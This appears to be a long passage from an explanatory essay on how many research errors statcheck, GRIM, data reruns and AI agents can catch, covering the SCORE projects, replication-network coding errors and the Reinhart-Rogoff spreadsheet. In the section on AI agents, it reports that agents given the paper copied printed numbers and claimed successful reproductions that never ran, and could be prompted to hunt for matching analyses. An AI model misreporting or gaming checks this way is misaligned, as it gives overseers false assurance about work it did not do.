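The main disagreement about missed errors is whether to count results that statcheck never read. Schmidt counted 29 correct flags, 19 false alarms and an estimated 27 missed errors among 1,120 tests, of which statcheck had failed to read 435. About 5 per cent of all the tests were truly inconsistent. At that rate, the unread tests would contain about 22 of the missed errors, leaving 5 among the tests statcheck did read. It would then have caught 29 of 34 errors in those tests, or 85.3 per cent, which is the bottom of the developers' range. The overall accuracy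 figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anything would be right about the 95 per cent of results that are consistent.

Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, focused on the results that statcheck fails to read. He tested the program on 187 short strings and found that it missed results that, for instance, had a semicolon where the APA format has a comma, or had the degrees of freedom in square brackets. It also mistook some statistics for others, treating R², a measure of how well a model fits, as a chi-square test. Böschen concluded that nobody should use statcheck to look for errors.

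Böschen's strings show what statcheck can miss, but not how often real papers contain such cases. According to the statcheck website, the program detects about 60 per cent of the significance tests in typical psychology journals. Nuijten replied to him in 2025 that statcheck does what it is designed to do, though she acknowledges that it does not reliably detect every result. In estimating the share of flaws that mechanical checks can catch, missed results matter less than false alarms, because a reader can still recompute a missed p-value by hand.

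The one-in-eight figure for decision inconsistencies is fairly reliable. Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with an earlier manual check of 49 psychology articles, in which the checkers found at least one decision inconsistency in 14.3 per cent of articles. Statcheck flagged 1.0 per cent of results as decision inconsistencies, against 0.9 per cent by hand, though these rates are based on only eight and ten cases respectively. It overstated the rate of inconsistencies of all kinds, at 7.2 per cent of results against 4.3 per cent by hand.

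### How many of these errors change a conclusion?

Many decision inconsistencies involve p-values just above .05. In *Checking your Stats, and Some Errors we Make*, Lakens (2015) examined the 3,581 decision inconsistencies in the psychology data. In 963 of them, over a quarter, the authors had written "p < .05" when the recomputed value was between .05 and .06. Such an error turns a non-significant result into a significant one, but the strength of the evidence hardly changes. Lakens also attributed roughly 350 of the 3,581 to mistakes by statcheck.

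A larger mismatch isn't necessarily more serious. In *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, an Association for Psychological Science interview, Nuijten gives the example of a reported p-value below .001 that recomputes to .80. The authors may have typed a t of 1.5 when they meant 10.5, in which case the conclusion is fine. She is more suspicious of a .06 reported as below .05, because someone may have rounded it down to improve the paper's chances of publication.

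Etemady and Roettger read the sentences containing 164 decision inconsistencies. In 155 cases they could tell how the authors had interpreted the result. In 132 of these (85 per cent), the interpretation agreed with the printed p-value. In the other 23 it agreed with the recomputed one, so the printed p-value was probably a misprint.

Etemady and Roettger treat the 132 as true decision inconsistencies with potential consequences for theory, which is probably too many. If the misprint is in the t statistic, the printed p-value is correct, and the authors' interpretation will agree with it because their conclusion is sound. Three of the five real mistakes in Schmidt's papers were of this kind, in an F value or the degrees of freedom. Telling a misprinted statistic from a wrong p-value usually requires the data.

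None of these studies counted how many errors affected a paper's main conclusion. As Nuijten and colleagues point out, statcheck cannot distinguish a test of the central hypothesis from a side check, such as whether participants noticed what the experimenters had changed.

Suppose a paper's main conclusion depends on two tests, and that these are no more error-prone than the rest. With decision inconsistencies in 1.4 per cent of tests, about 2.8 per cent of papers would have one in at least one of those two tests. Subtracting a tenth for statcheck's mistakes and 15 per cent for misprinted p-values leaves a rough estimate of 2 per cent.

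The true figure would be higher if authors are careless with the results they most want, and lower if many of the 132 cases were misprinted test statistics or if other evidence in the papers supports the same conclusions. Two per cent of papers would be a fifth of those with a consequential flaw of some kind if 10 per cent of all papers have one, and one in 25 if half do.

### What happens in a meta-analysis

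An error that leaves a paper's own conclusion intact can still distort a *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Nuijten and Polanin (2020) explain in *statcheck* that researchers often calculate effect sizes from reported test statistics. If a paper comparing two groups of 15 people reports t = 1.90 with p = .03, the t converts to an effect of 0.69 standard deviations. But the two numbers don't match, and if the p-value is the correct one, t should be 2.29 and the effect 0.84. The meta-analysis would then include the wrong effect without any sign of a problem.

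Meta-analyses also contain errors. Nuijten and Polanin ran statcheck on 402 of them, but only 87 reported results in a form it could read. Of those, 39.1 per cent had at least one inconsistency and 8 per cent had a decision inconsistency.

The Springer Nature Communities post reanalyzes a meta-analysis of eight studies on whether people behave less ethically when their self-control is depleted. Statcheck and GRIM flagged four of the eight, and removing those four raised the estimated effect from 0.22 to 0.55.

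That is a large change, but it doesn't show that 0.55 is closer to the truth. Three of the four removed studies had found a negative effect, so removing them for any reason would have raised the average. The flagged errors may have been misprints in numbers that the meta-analysis never used. Correcting the errors would better test how much they matter, but would often require the original data.

### Black plastic spatulas

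In 2024 a simple multiplication error became international news. In *From e-waste to living space*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder tested black plastic household items for flame retardants, chemicals that manufacturers add to electronics and that can end up in recycled plastic. They found these chemicals in 17 of 20 items, as National Geographic's *Here's why everybody is currently avoiding black plastic kitchen utensils* reports, and many people considered throwing out their spatulas.

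The paper estimated that contaminated utensils could expose someone to 34,700 nanograms of one flame retardant a day. According to Slashdot's *Huge Math Error Corrected In Black Plastic Study*, the paper compared this with a US safety limit of 42,000 nanograms for a 60-kilogram person. The limit is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, and 60 times 7,000 is 420,000. The estimated exposure was therefore about 8 per cent of the limit, not 83 per cent.

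Liu and her co-authors corrected the number but kept their conclusion that the products were contaminated and could expose people to high levels of flame retardants. Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* reports that they still called the revised findings alarming.

The correction doesn't change the measurements of the plastic, so the claim that the items are contaminated still stands. The claim about high exposure is harder to defend at 8 per cent of the limit than at 83. The comparison with the limit was probably the most important number in the paper for someone deciding whether to keep a spatula, and it was wrong by a factor of ten. Whether the flaw is consequential depends on which of these claims is the main one, which can't be determined by checking the multiplication.

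Statcheck and GRIM would have missed the error because it involved neither a significance test nor an average of whole numbers. A person, or an AI tool that searches papers for mistakes, had to notice that the multiplication was worth checking. The first correction, published in February 2025, left another error in place. A second, *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (2025), followed in September and concerned the formula for the exposure estimate itself.

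### Journals that run statcheck before publication

*Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* have made statcheck part of peer review. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compares error rates before and after the change in these journals with those in two similar journals that had not adopted it. It covers more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 results. Inconsistencies and decision inconsistencies both fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck.

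The journals chose to adopt the program, so other changes in their editorial practice may explain part of the difference. The outcome also covers only results that a program could extract from the text, which often excludes those in tables or unusual formats. Still, showing authors their inconsistencies before publication probably has some effect.

If more journals do this, the share of flaws that mechanical checks can catch will fall in published papers, because authors will already have fixed some of those flaws. The share may not fall in drafts, so an AI critic would encounter more such flaws in manuscripts than in published papers.

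## What turns up when the original data and code are run again?

Statcheck and GRIM test only published numbers. Finding a mistake like the 99s in the hypothetical walking study requires the original data and code. Two large projects published in *Nature* in April 2026 give a good idea of how often those files are available and what people find in them.

### How often a rerun is possible

For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, part of the SCORE programme, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. They searched for each paper's data and code, and emailed the authors if either was missing. They obtained the data for only 144 papers (24 per cent). For another 38, they found source data, such as census records, from which an analyst could rebuild the dataset.

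Analysts then tested 143 papers. They called a claim precisely reproduced if every statistic they compared, such as the sample size, the effect and the p-value, matched the published one. An approximate match allowed effects to differ by up to 15 per cent and p-values by up to 0.05. By these standards, 53.6 per cent of the papers reproduced precisely and 73.5 per cent at least approximately.

Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026):

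| What the analysts had | Precise match | At least approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 77% | 91% |
| A dataset rebuilt from public sources | 11% | 38% |
| All 143 papers | 54% | 74% |

Papers with data but no code fell in between. The analysts confirmed at least an approximate match for only 17.5 per cent of all 600 papers. Many of the others may be accurate, but nobody outside the original team can tell.

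Data availability varied widely by field. Miske and colleagues could get data for 54 per cent of papers in political science, 39 per cent in economics and 3 per cent in education, according to their accepted manuscript, whose counts differ slightly from the published ones. Journal policy probably explains part of this variation. Data were available for 16 per cent of papers in journals with no rules on sharing, and for 66 to 100 per cent in journals that required sharing, depending on the type of rule. Of the 62 journals, 27 per cent required data sharing in 2018 and 52 per cent did by mid-2025, so more recent papers should be easier to check.

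### What a failed rerun means

About a quarter of the tested papers did not reproduce even approximately, but most of these failures probably weren't caused by serious mistakes in the papers. By the manuscript's counts, about 25 of the 40 failures came from rebuilt datasets. An analyst who downloads the same census has to guess which records the authors dropped and how they grouped the answers, and a wrong guess can change the result. Miske and colleagues also counted seven papers as failures because the analysts started work and found the materials insufficient.

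The papers with both data and code are a better test, since running the original files should produce the published numbers. Of these, 9 per cent failed to reproduce even approximately and 23 per cent failed to reproduce precisely. Some mismatches must be real errors in the papers, such as a table copied from an earlier version of the analysis. Others could come from a change in software or a mistake by the analyst.

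A mismatch is also weak evidence about whether the conclusion holds. If a paper reports an effect of 0.40 and the rerun gives 0.50, the paper fails the test even though the evidence for the effect may have become stronger. If a p-value moves from 0.04 to 0.06, the claim can still count as approximately reproduced, even though the result is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The reproduction rate is therefore a poor guide to the number of consequential flaws, even among papers with all their data and code available.

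### Papers that reproduce and still contain errors

The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published studies, read the code as well as running it. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) covers the network's first 110 rechecked papers, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, all published in leading journals in 2022 or 2023. Small teams each took one paper and spent an average of 13 working days on it. Many teams started at a one-day event called a replication game.

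More than 85 per cent of the results the teams examined were computationally reproducible. The sample is favourable, because all 12 journals require authors to share data and code, and at most of them a data editor or outside staff had run the code before publication.

A sharing policy does not always have this effect. For comparison, Abel Brodeur looked up 75 papers from 2022 in the *Journal of Development Economics*, which also has a mandatory policy. Brodeur and colleagues report in their supplement that 47 had no replication package, or only a promise to provide one on request. Brodeur wrote to the authors who had not supplied one, and seven then did.

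Despite the high reproduction rate, the teams found coding errors in 26 of the 110 papers, or about a quarter. They looked for errors that could have affected a paper's claims and ignored trivial problems such as missing software packages and broken file paths.

| What the coding error affected | Papers |
|---|---|
| Control variables, the other factors an analysis adjusts for | 10 |
| The sample or the observations in it | 8 |
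| The main independent variable, usually the supposed cause | 5 |
| The dependent variable, or outcome | 4 |
| The method of estimation | 2 |
| Inference, such as how the analysis measures uncertainty | 2 |
| Something else | 5 |

Some papers appear in more than one row.

Rerunning a script repeats any mistake in it, as happened in the walking study, so the reproduction rate and the error rate can both be high. The data editors who ran the code before publication did not look for coding errors, so their approval meant only that the files produced the printed numbers. To find a mistake, someone has to compare what the code does with the method described in the paper.

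In a study of land reform in El Salvador, Montero compared estates owned by their workers with estates run by outside owners and concluded, among other things, that cooperative ownership raised workers' incomes and made wages more equal. According to the reproducers' report, which Brodeur and colleagues summarise, three-quarters of the observations behind that conclusion were duplicates.

Duplicate records can make weak evidence look strong. If each worker appears four times and the analysis treats the copies as different people, the sample looks four times as large. The average stays the same, but the standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty) halves and the t statistic doubles. A t of 1.2, which is far from significant, becomes 2.4, which is significant at the 0.05 level.

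A program can find duplicate rows in seconds if someone thinks to check for them. The reproducers' other objection to the income result was that Montero had calculated inequality over too few workers for the figure to be meaningful. A program can check for this only after someone decides how many workers are enough. The reproducers concluded that the corrected data gave no credible evidence about the effect on incomes or inequality. Montero has published a reply.

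Other errors in the same collection made little difference. In a study on women members of parliament, the reproducers found a mistake that had dropped a handful of cases. The original authors thanked them and reported that the results were substantively the same after correcting it. In a study of smartphone use, the total time recorded for some participants did not equal the sum of its parts. A mechanical check can clearly identify this kind of error, but it had no major effect on the results.

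### How many coding errors change a conclusion?

Brodeur and colleagues write that not all the coding errors affect the conclusions, but that several were major. They do not report how many of the 26 papers would have needed a different conclusion. They list four kinds of major error: large numbers of duplicated observations, a treatment variable mislabelled for many or all observations, a statistical model with missing terms, and a model other than the one the paper described.

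If each of those occurred in just one paper and overturned a main conclusion, about 4 per cent of the 110 papers would have a consequential coding error. This is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The figure is about twice the rough estimate for wrong p-values in psychology, but the fields and methods differ too much for the comparison to be very informative.

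The teams probably missed some errors. Fewer than half the replication packages contained both the raw data and the complete code for cleaning it. For the rest, the teams started from a file that the authors had already merged, filtered and recoded, so they could not find mistakes made in those steps. For example, they could not check how the authors had decided which people to include in the analysis.

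One study of financial bubbles had its empirical data typed directly into the code. The team reproduced the study's main figures without trouble, but rerunning the code could not reveal the problems it found when it tried to rebuild the data from the original sources. It could match the credit series only by setting a smoothing parameter to 10 billion, where the usual value for quarterly data is 1,600. The main empirical findings largely held when the team used its own version of another series, the ratio of stock-market value to national income, but some secondary findings did not hold with its version of the credit series.

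Rewriting an analysis in different software, or without looking at the original code, is a more demanding test. Teams did this for 23 studies and found identical results in ten, minor differences in ten and major differences in three. Another team ran one paper's original code in a different version of the statistics program R and found that about half of the paper's main claims no longer held. A later version of R had changed how it generates random numbers. A result that depends on which random numbers the computer draws is not a sound basis for a conclusion. A mechanical check can expose this weakness by running the same code with a hundred different random seeds.

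Coding errors also cause less argument than most other flaws. After the reproducers and the original authors exchanged comments, they always agreed on whether a coding error existed, although they sometimes disagreed about its importance. Most of the remaining disputes were about whether the reproducers' alternative analyses were valid.

### Trying other reasonable analyses

Those alternative analyses were tests of robustness. The teams changed the control variables, the sample, the measure of the outcome or the statistical method, then compared the new estimate with the published one. Of the estimates that were originally significant, 72 per cent stayed significant and in the same direction. The rate was 78 per cent when the team changed how it measured the supposed cause, and only 45 per cent when it changed how it measured the outcome. (SCORE used a different test, in which 74 per cent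 of independent reanalyses reached the original conclusion.)

The missing 28 per cent is not a rate of serious flaws. Brodeur and colleagues found an unusual number of published results just above the threshold for significance, a common sign that researchers or journals have favoured results that clear it. Almost any change to the analysis will push some of these below the threshold. The median reanalysis gave an effect 99 per cent as large as the published one, and only three of the studies with significant results lost significance on every result reanalysed.

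The rate also depends on who does the testing. Teams with more coding experience found lower robustness, perhaps because they knew better where to look, so the figure might have been below 72 per cent if all the teams had been expert. Authors can also reasonably object that a particular alternative analysis makes no sense, so robustness tests produce a good deal of evidence about fragile results but few conclusions that both sides have to accept.

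### Reinhart and Rogoff on debt and growth

The best-known coding error in economics shows how a mechanical mistake can be blamed for a change in results that mostly had other causes. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff studied 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. They sorted each country's years into four bands by the ratio of public debt to gross domestic product (GDP). Average growth was 4.1 per cent a year in the lowest band, 2.8 per cent in each of the next two, and −0.1 per cent in the highest, where debt exceeded 90 per cent of GDP. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper to support cutting public spending.

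Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, could not reproduce these averages from public data. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent him their working spreadsheet. *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2014) describes what it contained.

The famous mistake was a formula that stopped five rows too early, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The spreadsheet also lacked data for Australia, Canada and New Zealand from several years just after the Second World War, when all three had high debt. Reinhart and Rogoff had averaged the years within each country, then given every country equal weight, regardless of how many years it had spent in the band.

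These choices compounded one another in New Zealand's case. With its early years missing, the country had only one year of high debt in the data, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 per cent (entered as 7.9 because of a copying error). That year counted as much as Britain's 19 years of high debt, in which growth averaged 2.4 per cent. Only seven countries were left in the high-debt band, so New Zealand's one year lowered the overall average by about 1.3 percentage points.

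The effect of each correction can be worked out from the country averages that Herndon and colleagues report. In this table, each row keeps the corrections above it:

| Correction | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (as published) | −0.1% |
| Fix the copying slip | 0.0% |
| Fix the formula, which restores Belgium | 0.3% |
| Restore the missing years | 1.9% |
| Give every year in every country equal weight | 2.2% |

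The formula accounts for 0.3 of the 2.3 points. The missing years account for most of the rest if they are restored before the weighting is changed. If the weighting is changed first, it raises the average from 0.3 to 1.9, and restoring the missing years then adds only 0.3. The order matters because either correction removes most of New Zealand's influence.

Fixing only the formula and the copying slip would still have left an alarming gap in average growth, with 0.3 per cent above the 90 per cent line and around 3 per cent in the band below it.

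The other two problems are harder to classify. A mechanical check could find the missing years by comparing the spreadsheet with the period stated in the paper, but that wouldn't establish whether leaving them out was an error. Reinhart and Rogoff replied that their debt data were still incomplete when they wrote the paper. The weighting is a matter of judgement, because weighting countries equally gives one unusual year far too much influence, while weighting years equally lets a few countries with long spells of debt dominate the average. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong but defended their weighting. They also pointed out that the medians in their paper showed a gap of about one percentage point, similar to the gap in the corrected averages.

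The corrections don't show whether debt slows growth. In the corrected figures, growth still falls from 4.2 per cent in the lowest debt band to 2.2 per cent in the highest, but slow growth can also cause high debt. If a country's debt is 85 per cent of GDP and its economy shrinks by 6 per cent, the ratio passes 90 per cent without any new borrowing. The government will probably borrow as well, because tax revenue falls in a recession.

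Something else can also cause both high debt and low growth. The United States spent four years in the top debt band, from 1946 to 1949, and its economy shrank by an average of 2 per cent a year. It had borrowed to fight the war, and output fell when the war effort ended, so even accurate figures for those years provide almost no evidence of how debt affects growth.

In *Reinhart/Rogoff and Growth in a Time Before Debt* (2013), the economist Arindrajit Dube tried to determine whether high debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt. He found that a country's debt ratio was more closely related to its growth in the preceding years than in the following ones, as one would expect if slow growth were raising debt. Anyone can repeat this calculation, which uses the same sort of data as the original paper. The result makes the original interpretation less plausible but doesn't settle the question,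 since a government might also borrow in anticipation of a slump. Any economist could have raised the most important doubt about the original paper, whether debt was causing the slow growth, without opening the spreadsheet.

### AI agents that rerun published analyses

A person may need days to get somebody else's code working, which is one reason so few people try. AI agents can now do much of this work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, with 221 results to reproduce. The researchers removed identifying details from the files and blocked web searches.

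Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 per cent of the tasks right, and got every task right for 78.0 per cent of the papers. For Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1 and 35.8 per cent. Much of the difference came from practical obstacles such as missing software packages and file paths that existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code got past all of these, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8 per cent of the tasks. Both models date from early 2026, so current ones probably do better.

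The agents probably weren't relying on memory. Claude Code could fully identify only 11 per cent of the papers from the anonymised files, and neither agent did noticeably worse on papers published after its training data ended.

These scores measure how well an agent can run an analysis, not how well it can find errors in one. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. An agent got full marks for reproducing the expected number, even if the script contained a coding error like those in the economics papers, and it could not earn credit for noticing the error.

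On the ten impossible tasks, both agents correctly reported every time that they could not reproduce the result when they did not have the published paper. When they also had the paper as a PDF, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3 per cent and Codex's to 90 per cent, because the agents tended to copy the printed number instead of reporting that the analysis could not run. An agent that does this will report a successful check when the files are inadequate and no check took place. Ten tasks is a small sample, even with three runs of each.

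Alizadeh and colleagues also found that the wording of a prompt could push agents to search for an analysis that matched the published result instead of running the code as supplied. Withholding the paper would prevent both problems, but an agent needs the paper to notice that the code differs from the paper's description. One agent might run the code without seeing the paper, while another compares the code and its output with the text. A person could then confirm any mismatch by looking at the relevant lines.

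Agents can also write new analysis code from the paper's description. This might expose a mistake in the authors' script, because the new code would not inherit it. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tests this approach on papers from the Institute for Replication. With the strongest models, just over 40 per cent of the coefficients and standard errors the agents produced matched the published ones exactly after rounding. Descriptive statistics, such as averages, were easier to reproduce than the main results.

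With that many mismatches, a different number is weak evidence of an error in the original analysis. The agent may have misread the method, or the paper may have left out a step that the original code performs correctly. Someone still has to find where the two scripts diverge and work out which one is right. That will be easy if the cause is a mislabelled column. If the paper doesn't specify which observations to drop, both scripts may be reasonable, and the disagreement is then about how robust the result is.

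## How many failed replications trace back to computation?

Reruns and alternative analyses use the original data. If chance produced a misleading pattern in those data, even a perfect analysis will reproduce it. A replication uses new data, so it can expose a false finding in a paper whose numbers are all correct.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 274 claims from 164 papers, carried out as part of the SCORE programme. The papers appeared between 2009 and 2018 and had reported a positive result for every claim tested. Some replication teams collected new data, while others found existing data that the original study had not used. The teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance.

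By the most common standard, a replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. That happened for 55.1 per cent of the claims and, counting each paper once, for 49.3 per cent of the papers. The new result was significant but had the opposite pattern for about 10 per cent of papers, and it was not significant for about 40 per cent.

The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 means that one variable accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in another, compared with 1 per cent for a correlation of 0.10.

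Tyner and colleagues did not investigate why particular claims failed to replicate. But SCORE also reran original analyses, and the results put a rough limit on how many of the failures could come from miscalculation.

### How far the two kinds of failure overlap

At SCORE's rates, about 51 of every 100 papers would fail to replicate and about 26 would fail to reproduce even approximately. If these failures were unrelated, about 13 papers would fail both tests, or a quarter of the failed replications. If every paper that failed to reproduce also failed to replicate, about 26 would fail both, or half of the failed replications.

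The figure of 26 overstates the number of errors, because most of those failures came from rebuilt datasets. Among papers with shared data and code, 9 per cent failed reproduction. At that rate, papers that failed reproduction would account for at most 18 per cent of the 51 failed replications, and only if all of them also failed replication.

The real overlap is probably smaller. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found pairwise correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 among reproducibility, robustness and replicability. Whichever figure describes reproducibility and replicability, the link between them is weak, and −0.23 to 0.30 is a plausible range for it.

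If *p* and *q* are the two failure rates and *r* is the correlation between failing one test and failing the other, the fraction of papers that fail both is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

With *p* = 0.51, *q* = 0.26 and *r* = 0.30, this gives 0.133 + 0.066 = 0.199, so about 20 papers in 100 would fail both tests. The table shows the overlap as a share of the 51 failed replications.

| Link between the two kinds of failure | If 26 papers in 100 fail to reproduce | If 9 in 100 fail to reproduce |
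|---|---|---|
| Correlation of −0.23 | 16% | 3% |
| None | 26% | 9% |
| Correlation of 0.30 | 39% | 17% |
| Complete overlap | 51% | 18% |

The right-hand column better reflects errors in the papers themselves, but using it means assuming that papers with shared data and code fail to replicate as often as the rest.

Even these shares overstate how many replications fail because of a computing error. Some papers would fail both to reproduce and to replicate by coincidence, even if the two failures were unrelated, and correcting their arithmetic would not make the findings replicate. Only the overlap beyond what coincidence would produce could be due to the errors. With a correlation of 0.30 and nine papers in 100 failing to reproduce, eliminating the errors would reduce the failed replications from 51 to about 46 at best. Part of that extra overlap may have another cause, since a team careless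 with its code may also be careless in running its experiments.

The estimate could also be too low, because reruns miss coding errors in the original script. The rough guess for economics and political science was that such errors overturn a main conclusion in 4 per cent of papers. If all those papers reproduced but failed to replicate, the ceiling would rise from nine papers to 13, about a quarter of the failed replications.

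The share of failures also depends on the standard for a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 standards, which gave success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The most generous combines the original and new data in one estimate, so the original result counts towards its own confirmation. The strictest requires the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error, which narrows as the new sample grows. Nine papers would be 36 per cent of the failures under the generous standard and 13 per cent under the strict one.

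Averages like these also combine very different kinds of research. In *Critical Metascience Roundup*, Rubin summarises Devezer and Buzbas's argument that an average replication rate across such varied literatures is misleading. The same objection applies to the bound, which could be far too high for one field and too low for another.

### Education and economics

A field's reproducibility can be a poor predictor of its replicability. Abatayo and colleagues found that education had the highest replication rate of the six fields and the lowest reproducibility, while economics had the lowest replication rate and nearly the highest reproducibility. The sample sizes below come from *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026), which reanalysed 225 of the SCORE replications.

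| | Education | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Replicability | 63% | 43% |
| Reproducibility | 25% | 70% |
| Papers in the replication sample | 13 | 24 |
| Median size of the original samples | 9,189 | 194 |

Education's poor reproducibility probably has more to do with limited access to data than with mistakes. Education researchers rarely shared their data, so most reruns in that field must have used rebuilt datasets. Economists shared their data far more often.

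Sample size probably explains part of the difference in replication. Chance affects an average over 9,000 pupils much less than an average over 194 people in an economics experiment, and almost a third of the original economics samples had fewer than 50. Although anyone can read the sample size in the paper, a small sample isn't an error in calculation.

The contrast may be partly due to chance. With so few papers, the plausible range for replicability is 32 to 86 per cent in education and 28 to 64 per cent in economics. Tyner and colleagues found no significant difference between the six fields.

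### When analysts disagree about the same data

A finding can also depend on the choice of analysis. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 papers and had at least five analysts test each claim on the original data, in whatever way they thought best. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

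Only 34 per cent of the effects calculated in the reanalyses were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57 per cent were within 0.20. The conclusions were more stable. Of the reanalyses, 74 per cent supported the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect.

All the analysts agreed with the original paper on 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half agreed with it on 80. Agreement was higher for claims from experiments than for claims from observational studies, probably because analysts of experiments have fewer decisions to make about which other factors to adjust for.

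Computing errors in the original papers can explain little of this disagreement, because Aczel and colleagues had already excluded papers whose published results they could not reproduce. Analysts who rated their statistical expertise higher also came no closer to the original results. Most of the variation came from defensible choices.

The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects. The median was 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.43 in the original papers, a drop of about a fifth. The original authors may have favoured analyses that gave larger effects, or the reanalysts may have favoured ones that gave smaller effects. Tyner and colleagues found a drop of more than half with new data, so choices of analysis probably explain only part of that drop. The comparison is loose because the two projects covered different sets of papers.

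### How correct calculations produce false findings

The usual explanation for the rest is a combination of chance, small samples and selective publication, none of which requires a calculation error.

Suppose 1,000 teams each test one idea, and 200 of the ideas are right and 800 are wrong. The samples are small, so a team with a right idea has only a 40 per cent chance of getting a significant result (the study's *statistical power*). At the usual threshold of 0.05, a team with a wrong idea has a 5 per cent chance of getting one.

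Of the 200 teams with right ideas, 80 get a significant result, as do 40 of the 800 with wrong ideas. If journals publish only significant results, 120 papers appear and a third of them are false. Every p-value in those papers is correct, so statcheck will find nothing wrong, and rerunning the code will give the published numbers. If larger samples raised power to 90 per cent, 180 teams with right ideas would get a significant result alongside the same 40 with wrong ones, and the false share would fall to 18 per cent.

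Selective reporting within a study further raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose the team studying lunchtime walks had measured stress, sleep, mood, blood pressure and days off sick, and written up whichever outcome came out significant. If walking did nothing and the five outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. In practice the outcomes would be correlated, since people who sleep badly are often in a bad mood, so the chance would be lower but still well above 5 per cent.

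If all 1,000 teams did this, about 181 of the 800 wrong ideas would produce a publishable result. The 200 right ideas would also get five chances each, and about 184 would succeed if each affected all five outcomes. About half the published findings would then be false. A replication project with 95 per cent power would confirm about 49 per cent of the published findings. This matches the SCORE result for papers, but many other assumptions would produce the same figure.

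Low power also exaggerates real effects. The original studies in SCORE had a median sample of 206. With that many people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.10, every significant result overstates it by more than a third, and the average significant result would be about 0.18. A large replication would find a correlation closer to 0.10, so the effect would seem to have shrunk by nearly half even though both teams had calculated it correctly.

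Published research shows strong signs of selection for significant results. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues recorded every outcome that met their criteria, significant or not, and estimated that 89.6 per cent of the 3,066 outcomes were significant. *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences*, an analysis of original results from SCORE and an earlier replication project, estimates that only about 48 per cent of all the tests researchers ran, published or not, were significant. That estimate depends on a statistical model of how results reach publication.

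### Comparing a paper with its preregistration

Checking a paper's arithmetic can't detect switched outcomes, but other documents may reveal them. If the walking team had preregistered its study, the plan would name the main outcome, the sample size and the test, and anyone could compare each with the paper. They would find a mismatch if, for example, the plan named stress as the main outcome but the paper led with sleep.

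Comparing a paper's outcomes with those in its plan is close to a mechanical check, and software could do much of the matching. However, the plan is separate from the paper, the data and the code, so under a strict definition, detecting a switched outcome still requires new evidence, as detecting a mislabelled cell line does.

The check can't be used if the team never registered a plan. If the team planned only to measure "wellbeing", it could pick any of the five outcomes without departing from the plan. A mismatch may also have an innocent explanation, such as a blood-pressure monitor that broke in the second week, and a reader has to judge whether the explanation is convincing. An unexplained switch makes the p-value weaker evidence than it seems, but it doesn't prove that the result is false.

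Shared data can hint at unreported outcomes when there is no plan. If the walking team's file has columns for all five outcomes and the paper mentions one, a program can list the other four. But the team can delete those columns before sharing the file, and some unreported variables are unrelated to the claim.

Selective reporting can also distort the comparison between an original study and its replication. Van Aert and colleagues describe simulations by Freuli and others in which the original researchers reported outcomes or subgroups selectively. This raised the false positive rate of every tested method for judging whether a replication had succeeded. Preregistering the replication therefore doesn't fully solve the problem if the comparison still relies on the original result.

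An AI critic could easily compare a paper with its preregistered plan, but it may need to be told to look for one, because the systems Litvak tested overlooked missing preregistration statements.

### Predicting which findings will fail

A program might predict a failed replication without finding a specific error. Three teams in SCORE built automated systems to do this, and the Center for Open Science reports that none was consistently effective. Groups of people did better, and the best methods in two forecasting projects were right 76 and 78 per cent of the time. SCORE began in 2019, so current AI models may forecast better than those systems did.

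A study's z-value, its estimate divided by its standard error, is easy to compute and gives a useful clue to whether the result will replicate. A z-value of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences* estimates that an exact repeat of a study would succeed about 54 per cent of the time if the original result was only just significant, and more than 90 per cent of the time if its z-value was above 5. Actual replications succeeded less often than predicted, especially when the original evidence was modest.

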